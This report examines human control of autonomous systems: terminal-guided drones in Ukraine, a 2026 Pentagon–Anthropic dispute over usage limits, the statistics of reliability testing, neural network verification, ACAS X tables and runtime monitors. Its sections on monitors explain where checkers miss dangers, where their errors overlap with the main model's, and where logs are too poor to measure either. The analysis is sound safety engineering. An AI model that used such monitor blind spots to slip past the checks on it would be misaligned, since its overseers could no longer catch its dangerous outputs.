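In Ukraine, both sides use small attack drones that a pilot flies by live video. Jamming is often worst close to the target, and hills block the radio signal as the drone descends, so the link tends to fail on the final approach, when the pilot needs it most. Software for this stretch lets the pilot mark a target on the screen while the picture is still clear. A program on board then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, whether or not the pilot is still connected.

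Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without guidance and fewer than two with it. Her figures come from a war, not a controlled trial, and better crews may well have received the guided drones. Even half that gain would explain why armies want the software.

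The pilot has still chosen the target, so under the American definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon. But the pilot loses the chance to change his or her mind. At 100 km/h the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, long enough for a soldier to surrender or an ambulance to stop beside the vehicle. The tracker may also switch from the marked vehicle to a similar one next to it.

More ambitious versions leave less of the choice of target to the operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their path after losing the signal, then identify and prioritise targets using their own cameras. Parked bombers on a military airfield are a favourable case for this kind of targeting because they are large, distinctive and usually far from civilians.

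An army can sometimes counter jamming without resorting to autonomy. Russia and Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, so their control link can't be jammed. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag. An army that says it had to remove the operator may have had another option that was slower or less convenient.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

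In 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held one of the few public demonstrations of learned models controlling a military machine. The models flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against one flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots in the cockpit could disengage the model but, according to DARPA, never had to during the dogfights. The trial showed that a model can fly hard manoeuvres within safety rules while a person is able to disengage it. It did not involve live weapons or any decision about whom to attack.

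Two American prototype uncrewed fighters, built by General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025. Each is meant to accompany a crewed aircraft. The pilot will assign tasks, such as searching an area of sky, and the drone will work out how to fly them. Air Force officials say that a person will decide whether to use lethal force, but this is a stated intention, and neither aircraft has been in combat. The arrangement will come under strain when one pilot, busy trying to survive, receives requests for permission from several drones at once.

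### What pushes people out and what keeps them in

The military arguments for removing people are mainly about speed, jamming and numbers. A force that launches 1,000 drones under individual control needs 1,000 pilots and 1,000 working radio links. It needs only 50 people if each approves targets for 20 drones. But if those 20 drones reach their targets within the same minute, the person formally approving the strikes has three seconds for each, much less than the Israeli officer's 20. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, adds that the United States may feel compelled to field such weapons if its rivals do.

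Law and accountability are reasons to keep human oversight. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A model may be able to estimate whether an object is a tank, but whether destroying it justifies the danger to nearby civilians depends on what the commander is trying to achieve at the time. These duties fall on people, and if a swarm kills the wrong people after its targets have scattered, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Commanders also have a practical reason for caution, because a weapon that misidentifies targets may kill their own troops.

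Advocates of autonomy answer that people also misidentify targets, especially when tired or afraid, and that a machine can risk waiting. This is reasonable in principle, but no public data support it, because no army publishes a rate of mistaken attacks for its soldiers or its machines. Such a rate would also go out of date faster than a crash rate for cars, because an enemy, unlike people on the road, will build decoys to fool whatever model it faces.

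Choosing the mission is therefore adequate human judgment when the target type is distinctive, the area holds few civilians and the weapon operates only briefly. A radar-hunting weapon over open sea meets all three conditions. Choosing the mission is plainly inadequate in a city where fighters wear ordinary clothes, because almost everything that matters about a target becomes known only at the moment of attack, and a decision made an hour earlier cannot take account of it.

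### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department came into open conflict with the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models it was using, over who sets these limits. A departmental order of 9 January required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He added that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research on the problem. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a company deciding which lawful operations the department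 could carry out.

Both statements can be sincere. The department may have refused to sign a restriction on something it did not plan to do because plans can change faster than contracts. Another possible reason is that Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review, so "any lawful use" includes them. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the January order apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. This is doubtful, because the White House ordered an update of the directive in June, which suggests that it was still in force.

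In retaliation, the president told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department then designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation during the case.

The department's view prevailed in policy. The White House memorandum of June requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

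There is a good argument for the first part. Soldiers who depend on a system in battle should not find that its maker has switched it off, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. Yet a supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. A company that believes its model will misidentify targets can still warn the department, but it has less power than before to insist that the department act on the warning.

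### Geneva and the nuclear exception

International rules have moved slowly. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. The UN's target was a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. In September 2025 a group of 42 states said the Geneva draft was ready for negotiation. Experts met again in March 2026, with a mandate that ran until a review conference in November. Just Security noted in July that governments still disagreed on how to define the weapons.

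The definition matters because a ban on weapons that act with "no human involvement" would cover very little, since somebody always launches the weapon. But a treaty that required a person to choose each target would outlaw the ship's gun and the Harpy, which several armies have owned for decades. A workable rule would probably have to limit target types, areas and durations, and inspectors would struggle to verify even those limits because they exist in software.

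Governments have been much more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. Russia had made no equivalent public pledge at that point.

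The American, British and French wording covers more than the decision itself. If people need to control only the decision, a model could still interpret the satellite data that a president relies on to know whether missiles are on their way. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detection and communication take up much of that time, so a leader would have minutes to question the model's interpretation. Governments give up little by making these pledges, because no nuclear power gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war, and no outsider can inspect the warning systems to see whether a government is keeping its word.

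## Statistical theory: how much testing can prove

Even if an army published its weapons' error rates, or a carmaker reported a long run without a death, the amount of data would limit what anyone could conclude. A record with no failures can show only that the failure rate is probably below a certain level, and showing a lower rate takes a longer record. Aviation and nuclear regulators want rates so low that the necessary record is usually longer than anyone can collect.

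### The bound for failure-free testing

Suppose a component has a probability r of failing in any given hour, the same in every hour and regardless of what happened before. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

A tester wants a run so long that a component with failure rate r would probably have failed during it. At 95% confidence, such a component must have at most a 5% chance of a clean run. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

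n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r.

The same formula works for miles, patients or demands on a shutdown system. The 95% confidence level is how often the test would reject a component that fails at exactly the rate r, but it is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the component is safe. If 100 manufacturers each submitted such a component, about five would pass.

For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, r is 10⁻⁹ and the test takes about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years for one unit running day and night. For driving, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take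 about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If a failure occurs during the test, the test must run longer. If the tester allows one failure, the chance of seeing none or one must be at most 5%. The shortest test that meets this limit satisfies e^(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 4.74 ÷ r.

| Failures during the test | Exposure needed | For one failure per billion hours | For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
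|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ r | 3.0 billion hours | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ r | 4.7 billion hours | 435 million miles |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ r | 6.3 billion hours | 578 million miles |

The tester has to choose a row in advance. A company that chooses the row for no deaths, records one, and then extends the test to 435 million miles has given itself two chances to pass. A car whose death rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

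All of this only shows that a rate is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars must drive to show that their death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. With 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, this takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for Kalra and Paddock's fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Fleets have since grown, and 3,000 cars at the same unrealistic pace would cover 275 million miles in five months. But companies got fleets of that size by carrying passengers before they had collected the evidence.

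### Why cleverer testing did not help

Software engineers were debating how much testing can prove a generation before driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, considers a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its first failure would take an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to appear. Testing ten copies at once would cut this to 114,000 years.

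They then examined two ways of claiming more reliability than the test hours support. One is to extrapolate from debugging. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program's failure probability fell from 98% to 0.08% per input as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version errs once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two versions will err together about three times in a trillion runs. But in a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and their errors coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. Some inputs are hard no matter who writes the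 program. Neural networks trained on similar data probably also share weaknesses. Experiments can't rule this out, because showing that joint errors are rare enough takes as much testing as testing the whole system directly.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and take little time to test. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing drop to about 16 months. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so this saves no testing time for them.

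Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a clean run. The chance that a system that has run for t₀ hours will run for another t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. In one military command system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

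### How conventional software gets certified anyway

Airliners have flown with software in critical roles for decades, and nobody tested it for 3 billion hours first. Regulators rely on development assurance instead. Engineers also keep critical functions small and separate, and change proven designs in small steps. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification is practical only if engineers design the system to allow it.

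The guidance for avionics software offers no method for predicting failure rates because, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, its drafters did not trust the available ones. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success in the eleventh at 11/12, or about 92%. They concluded that following good practice is far from enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion.

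Engineers can check conventional code against its requirements and sometimes prove that it meets them, but they cannot do this for a network that recognises pedestrians. That difference is a reason to demand statistical proof for learned models that ordinary software never supplied, though a developer could fairly call the demand a double standard. EASA's learning assurance is an attempt to replace some of the missing evidence. Until regulators trust such replacements, the case for a learned component depends more on testing than the case for conventional software does, and testing reaches its limits sooner than other kinds of evidence.

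### What breaks the sum

The bound of 3 ÷ r is the best case. It assumes that the system and the mix of conditions it meets stay the same, and that each hour or mile is an independent trial.

**Changed software.** *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles by June 2026, nearly the 275 million in the calculation. Those miles would support the claim about deaths only if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars and the software had stayed the same throughout. The software changed during that period.

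A system's reliability depends on the conditions in which it operates. If a car drives 275 million miles in Phoenix without a failure, that is little evidence of how reliable it would be in snow.

**Failures that cluster.** Suppose a fleet's cameras fail in a kind of ice storm that comes once in ten years. The fleet may drive 300 million miles without a failure in three years and never encounter such a storm. For this hazard, the evidence should be counted in storms rather than miles, and the fleet has been through none. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, developed methods for tests in which one failure makes another more or less likely. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that if an assessor has any doubt about independence,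 a longer run without failure can eventually lower the confidence the assessor can justify. A very long run without failure may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

**Unrepresentative tests.** Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in 1% of encounters on dark, wet roads and never anywhere else. If such encounters make up 0.1% of the test but 2% of real driving, the measured failure rate is one in 100,000 while the true rate is one in 5,000, 20 times higher.

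Poor records can cause similar problems. Salako and Muhammad examined a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger, but a crude log may record only that it failed. They showed that an assessor who tries to be cautious when using such a log can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A log that distinguishes the two kinds of failure is hard to produce because, after the monitor brakes, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not.

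### Counting what engineers already know

The bound takes no account of what was known before the test. Bayesian methods start from a prior, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. When the test produces few or no failures, the result can depend mainly on the choice of prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits it.

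Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the remaining 10% of probability sits on a rate just above the human one. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Clean miles raise the odds, and the number needed is

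ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the answer rises to 476 million.

The method is sound, but most of the confidence has to come from the assessor's prior belief. If the assessor is already 90% confident, the required testing falls by a factor of four, so aviation's 3 billion hours would still be about 750 million. An assessor who starts at 95% could make the claim without any test. The saving also depends on having no failures. For a stricter target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, one death raises the method's requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1.15 billion under the simple bound.

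Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and contains no learned parts, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. The statistical argument for the learned model would then rest largely on this subsystem.

Researchers have calculated how much more testing a self-driving car needs after an update or a move to another city. If the car has driven 69 million clean miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs another 170 million, which is more than the original test. A company that updates its fleet every few weeks would rarely finish this testing before releasing the next version.

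### Proxies and simulation

Less serious events are more frequent, so they are easier to count. Kalra and Paddock put the American rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Showing that self-driving cars match that rate takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes of any kind, it takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. Showing a 20% improvement in injuries takes 161 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than that. A well-measured comparison of injury crashes can therefore be strong evidence about injuries.

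It is weaker evidence about deaths, because it depends on the assumption that driverless cars have the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers. Driverless cars might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still, very occasionally, drive into a road crew at full speed, which was the danger in Waymo's closed-lane incidents.

In simulation, developers can make rare events common. If another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles, they can simulate a cut-in every 100 miles and divide the resulting crash rate by 1,000. This technique, importance sampling, can greatly reduce the driving needed, but developers must know how often the event occurs in reality and how other drivers respond. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods generally need validated models of these factors. Simulation works very well for finding faults and comparing two versions of the software. However,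 its evidence for a very low failure rate is only as good as the simulator, and developers will not simulate hazards that nobody has thought of.

### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a network meets a condition for every input in a defined set. A common condition is local robustness, which means that no change to an image within a stated limit, such as a slight change in each pixel's brightness, alters the network's answer. A verification program typically works like this:

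1. It takes the permitted range of every input.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have, layer by layer.
3. If the lowest possible score for the right answer exceeds the highest possible score for any other, it has a proof.
4. If not, it splits the range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation, while searching for an input that breaks the condition. It stops when it has a proof, a counterexample or no time left.

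Step 2 overestimates the ranges. If x lies between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. These errors accumulate through the layers, so large networks need many splits.

An annual competition shows what researchers are trying to verify about neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) listed 13 tools and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 separate problems. These figures count the problems posed, and the tools do not solve all of them.

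| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller whose stability the tools try to prove | 275 | 6 |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The field is moving quickly. An AI system, Claude Code, did most of the work on the second-place tool over two months, and a new specification language lets users state conditions that compare several networks, or several runs of the same one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues call verification an open problem. Large language models have billions of parameters, and for bigger networks some tools offer only probabilistic guarantees based on samples, which again raises the question of whether the data are representative. Many proofs also assume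 exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so near a decision boundary the same network can give different answers on different software.

Engineers must still decide what to prove, however good their tools become. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, they can write down a condition such as "if the other aircraft is close and to the left, never advise a left turn", and a proof then covers every case in the stated range. But nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A proof that small changes do not affect the answer for 1,000 test photographs does not cover the next photograph, and if the original answer was wrong, it shows only that the network gives the same wrong answer for slightly altered versions. Proofs are therefore most useful for small controllers and least useful for perception, where driverless cars most need learned models.

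### Who can gather enough exposure

The table applies the bound to five uses. The cancer rate, fleet sizes and number of reactor demands are illustrative.

| Use | Claim | Clean exposure needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | Misses at most 1 cancer in 100 | 300 cancers, or 50,000 patients if 6 in 1,000 have cancer | Months in a large national programme |
| Driverless taxis | No more deaths per mile than human drivers | 275 million miles | A year or two for several thousand cars |
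| Airliner flight control | One catastrophe per billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 900 years for 1,000 aircraft |
| Reactor shutdown | Fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000 | 30,000 demands | 75 years for 400 reactors with one demand a year each |
| Autonomous weapons | Any stated rate of mistaken attacks | No fixed amount | Not applicable |

Cancer screening is the easiest to test because the acceptable error rate is fairly high and cases are plentiful. Studies are still expensive and slow, because real tools miss some cancers, so a study needs more than 300 cancers, and a missed cancer may take years to appear. For driving, testing is feasible for injuries and just becoming feasible for deaths, provided that companies can justify applying evidence from one software version to the next.

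Reactor protection is harder to classify. Real emergencies are far too rare to provide enough test cases, but engineers could simulate 30,000 of them in weeks. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that testing can demonstrate. Plants that need more protection have to get it from a separate system. For a learned model, the simulated emergencies may not resemble real ones, and too few real emergencies will occur in operation to check.

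The calculation does not hold in war, because it assumes a constant failure rate and the rate changes when an enemy adapts. A thousand correct identifications in exercises, or even in last month's fighting, therefore put no firm limit on next month's error rate.

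## Engineering designs that limit what a model can do

Testing alone can rarely prove a learned model safe enough for the most dangerous jobs, so engineers design the surrounding system to limit the harm from a wrong output. They can use the model only at the design stage, add a simple checker, confine the model to a safe range, or have it pass doubtful cases to a person. Each design makes safety depend on something other than the model, such as a table, a sensor or a threshold, which can also fail.

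### ACAS X: a probabilistic model turned into a table

Large airliners carry TCAS, a long-standing computer system that issues instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand and, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), have since lost the justification for some of its rules. The logic also relies on pilots responding in a standard way. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend while the TCAS instruction was to climb. The other pilot was descending as TCAS advised, and the rules did not reverse that advice.

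Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how its successor, ACAS X, gets its logic from a calculation instead:

1. Engineers build a statistical model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond.
2. They divide all possible encounters into a grid of up to 10 million states, defined by quantities such as relative altitude, climb rates and time to a potential collision.
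3. They assign costs: a very large one for a near-collision, a small one for any alert, and extra ones for reversing or strengthening an alert.
4. A computer starts at the moment of potential collision, where it knows the cost of every state, and works backwards. For each earlier state it tries every possible alert, averages the costs of the states that might follow, weighted by their likelihood, and keeps the cheapest option.
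5. The result is a table listing the cost of each action in each state. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and filled 300 megabytes.
6. Engineers replay the table against more than 100,000 recorded encounters and many simulated ones, adjust the costs and repeat. Regulators can then certify a fixed table.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near-collision is 2% with silence and 0.1% with a "climb" alert, the expected penalty is 200 points for silence and 10 + 1 = 11 for the alert, so the table selects the alert. If the chance with silence is only one in 20,000, the expected penalty for silence is half a point, so the table selects silence. People still decide how many nuisance alerts are worth one avoided collision, by setting these penalties.

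In flight, the system estimates the aircraft's situation once a second and looks up the best action in a table, and the pilot carries it out. The system is formally advisory, but the pilot has only seconds to respond and cannot redo the calculation. A4A, the US airline association, says such advisories "direct pilots". The pilot's main contribution is to fly the manoeuvre promptly, and the safety case depends on the lookup table.

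In simulation, ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. (The article reporting these results also gives the reduction in risk as 54%, but its risk figures, 0.048 against 0.090, support 47%.) On approaches to parallel runways, however, ACAS X issued more alerts than TCAS, 10,363 against 7,580, because the engineers had not modelled those approaches explicitly and the optimiser treated aircraft flying normally side by side as a threat.

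Design-time optimisation generally fails because its model of the world has a gap. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can degrade if real pilots respond differently from the modelled ones. The collision avoidance system ACAS X therefore assumes a range of pilot response times. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of simulated flight hours, about as many as the statistical bound requires for a failure rate of one in a billion hours. But the simulated pilots and intruder aircraft also come from models, and no number of simulated hours would reveal a mistake shared by the optimiser and the simulator.

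FlightGlobal reports that EU law nevertheless now accepts ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, as an alternative to the older system. A regulator can inspect a fixed table entry by entry, and the table's behavior does not change while it is in service.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

The version for large drones, ACAS Xu, also advises turns, and its tables are too big for many aircraft computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the memory needed at 4 gigabytes or more, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the tables. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) reported that 45 small networks took up 2.4 megabytes in place of a two-gigabyte table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision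 Avoidance Systems* (2018) reported that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

The networks' average performance hid a serious weakness. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the table 92–99% of the time where it advised no action, but only 57–70% of the time where it called for a turn. If 95% of states needed no action, a network that agreed with the table on 97% of those and 60% of the rest would still agree on about 95% of all states.

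A mismatch does not necessarily cause a collision, since a weak left turn may avoid one just as well as a strong left turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore examined whole flights. They worked backwards from collisions, second by second, to check whether any path from a safe distance led to one. Some paths did, even with perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line. A few thousand random simulations could easily miss such paths.

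*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved simplified collision avoidance networks safe, but a proof about one set of trained weights does not apply to another.

One remedy is to keep the network and store corrections for its mistakes. Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every point of the grid and saved each point where the output was wrong, along with the right answer, in a small table. In flight, the computer checks this "safety net" first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed. They could train and test on the same data, normally a basic error, because the grid contains every case the network will ever have to answer.

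For a simplified vertical system, the networks were correct at 97.8% of about 36 million grid points. The entries stored for the other 2.2%, some 800,000 of them, took up more than 99% of the combined 223 megabytes. The combination is correct at every grid point, but real aircraft fly between these points, and the software rounds their position to the nearest one. The demonstration also fixed or narrowed several quantities, such as aircraft speed, so a full system would be considerably larger.

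Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without a network, by rewriting each one as a diagram of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. This reduced 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory. Part of the reduction came from dropping the scores behind the advice, and without those scores the method handles only one intruder at a time. For that case, an exact method removes most of the reason to accept a network's errors.

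Boniol and colleagues also checked the tables against ten safety properties that earlier researchers had tested on the networks. Four of the ten failed in at least one table, including some that had been proved for certain networks. A perfect copy of the tables would violate the same properties, so matching the specification ensures safety only to the extent that the specification itself is safe.

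### Runtime monitors: a simple checker and a backup

ACAS X works because engineers could list every situation in advance, which they can't do for a street. An alternative is to let a complex controller run the machine while a simple mechanism can take over if needed. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to get the features of the first with the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008). Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises Sha's argument that reliability depends on a simple, dependable core, and that adding diverse versions may or may not help.

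A complicated sorting routine can be used safely even if nobody understands it, because a program can easily check whether it has returned the same items in the right order. If it hasn't, a slow but proven routine sorts the list again. This design is harder to apply to a moving machine, because the checker cannot undo a collision and has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent one.

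ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies the idea to aircraft, mainly drones. An input manager handles the data, a safety monitor checks for danger, a switch transfers control, and a recovery function brings the aircraft to safety. The supervised part does not have to meet the usual aviation standards, and developers can upgrade it after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This eases the problem that test results apply only to the version tested.

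European guidance is stricter, as EASA does not let an independent backup lower the assurance level of a learned component. The disagreement is about how far to trust the monitor. The model's quality matters only for performance if the monitor catches every dangerous output; otherwise, it also matters for safety.

#### When to switch

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches a stationary obstacle. The backup takes 0.5 seconds to act and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

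15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

The monitor must hand over at least 30 metres before the obstacle, whatever the learned driver has planned. The same rule keeps driverless metro trains apart. Engineers can check the rule on paper, but its inputs are harder to guarantee. The table shows what happens if the monitor switches at a reading of 30 metres but one assumption is wrong.

| Actual condition | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
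|---|---|---|
| As designed | 30 m | 0 |
| The sensor reads 5 m too far | 30 m, but only 25 m remain | 25 km/h |
| A wet road halves neither speed nor delay but cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 45 m | 34 km/h |
| The backup is a person who takes 2 s to react | 52.5 m | 54 km/h |

The last case matters because F3269 allows a person to serve as the recovery function. If the driver takes two seconds to react, the car reaches the obstacle just as the driver touches the brake.

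A designer who allows for all three problems at once needs 30 + 37.5 + 5 = 72.5 metres. On a city street, a parked van or a pedestrian is nearly always within that distance, so the backup would do much of the driving and the car would crawl. Limits this tight can cancel the benefit of a model. Better brakes and sensors shorten the distance, so they may improve the vehicle's usefulness more than a better model would.

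#### What the monitor can detect

F3269 uses ground-collision avoidance as an example. Such a system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and pulls the aircraft up at the last safe moment. This is a favourable example because terrain does not move, so the monitor can work from a stored map and needs no learned perception.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) states the aim more broadly, as keeping any unexpected behaviour in a learned component from affecting safety. The architecture can do this only for dangers that its monitor can detect. Radar can support the 30-metre rule because it can measure the distance to a solid object without learning, but it cannot tell that a row of cones closes a lane. A monitor for Waymo's closed-lane errors would have to recognise cones, signs and workers, and would probably need a learned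 model of its own.

A second learned model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose the main model misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If the errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if fog causes most of the errors, the monitor might miss half of the pedestrians that the main model misses, and the joint rate would be one in 20,000. Measuring this overlap requires detailed monitor logs, which Salako and Muhammad showed are hard to produce.

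Some checks can detect perception errors without a second recogniser. A pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames, or a truck that appears to hover above the road, suggests an error regardless of the cause. These checks only catch inconsistent mistakes, so they would miss the error if a model consistently reported a closed lane as open.

#### When the backup is unsafe

Simplex also assumes that the backup is safe wherever the switch might happen. Braking to a halt can be dangerous on a freeway. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, and pulling up to avoid a hill may take it towards other traffic. Engineers can write different backups for different places, but the system then has to choose among them, and each addition makes the trusted part more complex. Restricting the operational design domain to places where one backup works is often more convincing, though it gives up some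 of the service.

### Bounded optimisation: cooling a data centre

A monitor of this kind acts only once danger appears, but another design restricts the model to a safe range from the start and lets it search for the best setting within that range. Google's data-centre cooling system is a well-documented early example, which its developers Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

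From 2016, a learned model recommended settings and operators put them into effect. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could make the changes itself. In the version that followed, the control cycle ran every five minutes:

1. The system collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
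3. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and those that broke the operators' safety limits, then chose the most efficient of the rest.
4. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.
5. If the model broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch back to conventional rules at any time.

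Operators thus went from approving each action in advance to supervising the system with the power to veto, because they thought approving every action took more effort than it was worth. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control launched and about 30% better nine months later. These are the company's own figures and cover only the energy used for cooling. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the limits narrow, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen them as the technology matured.

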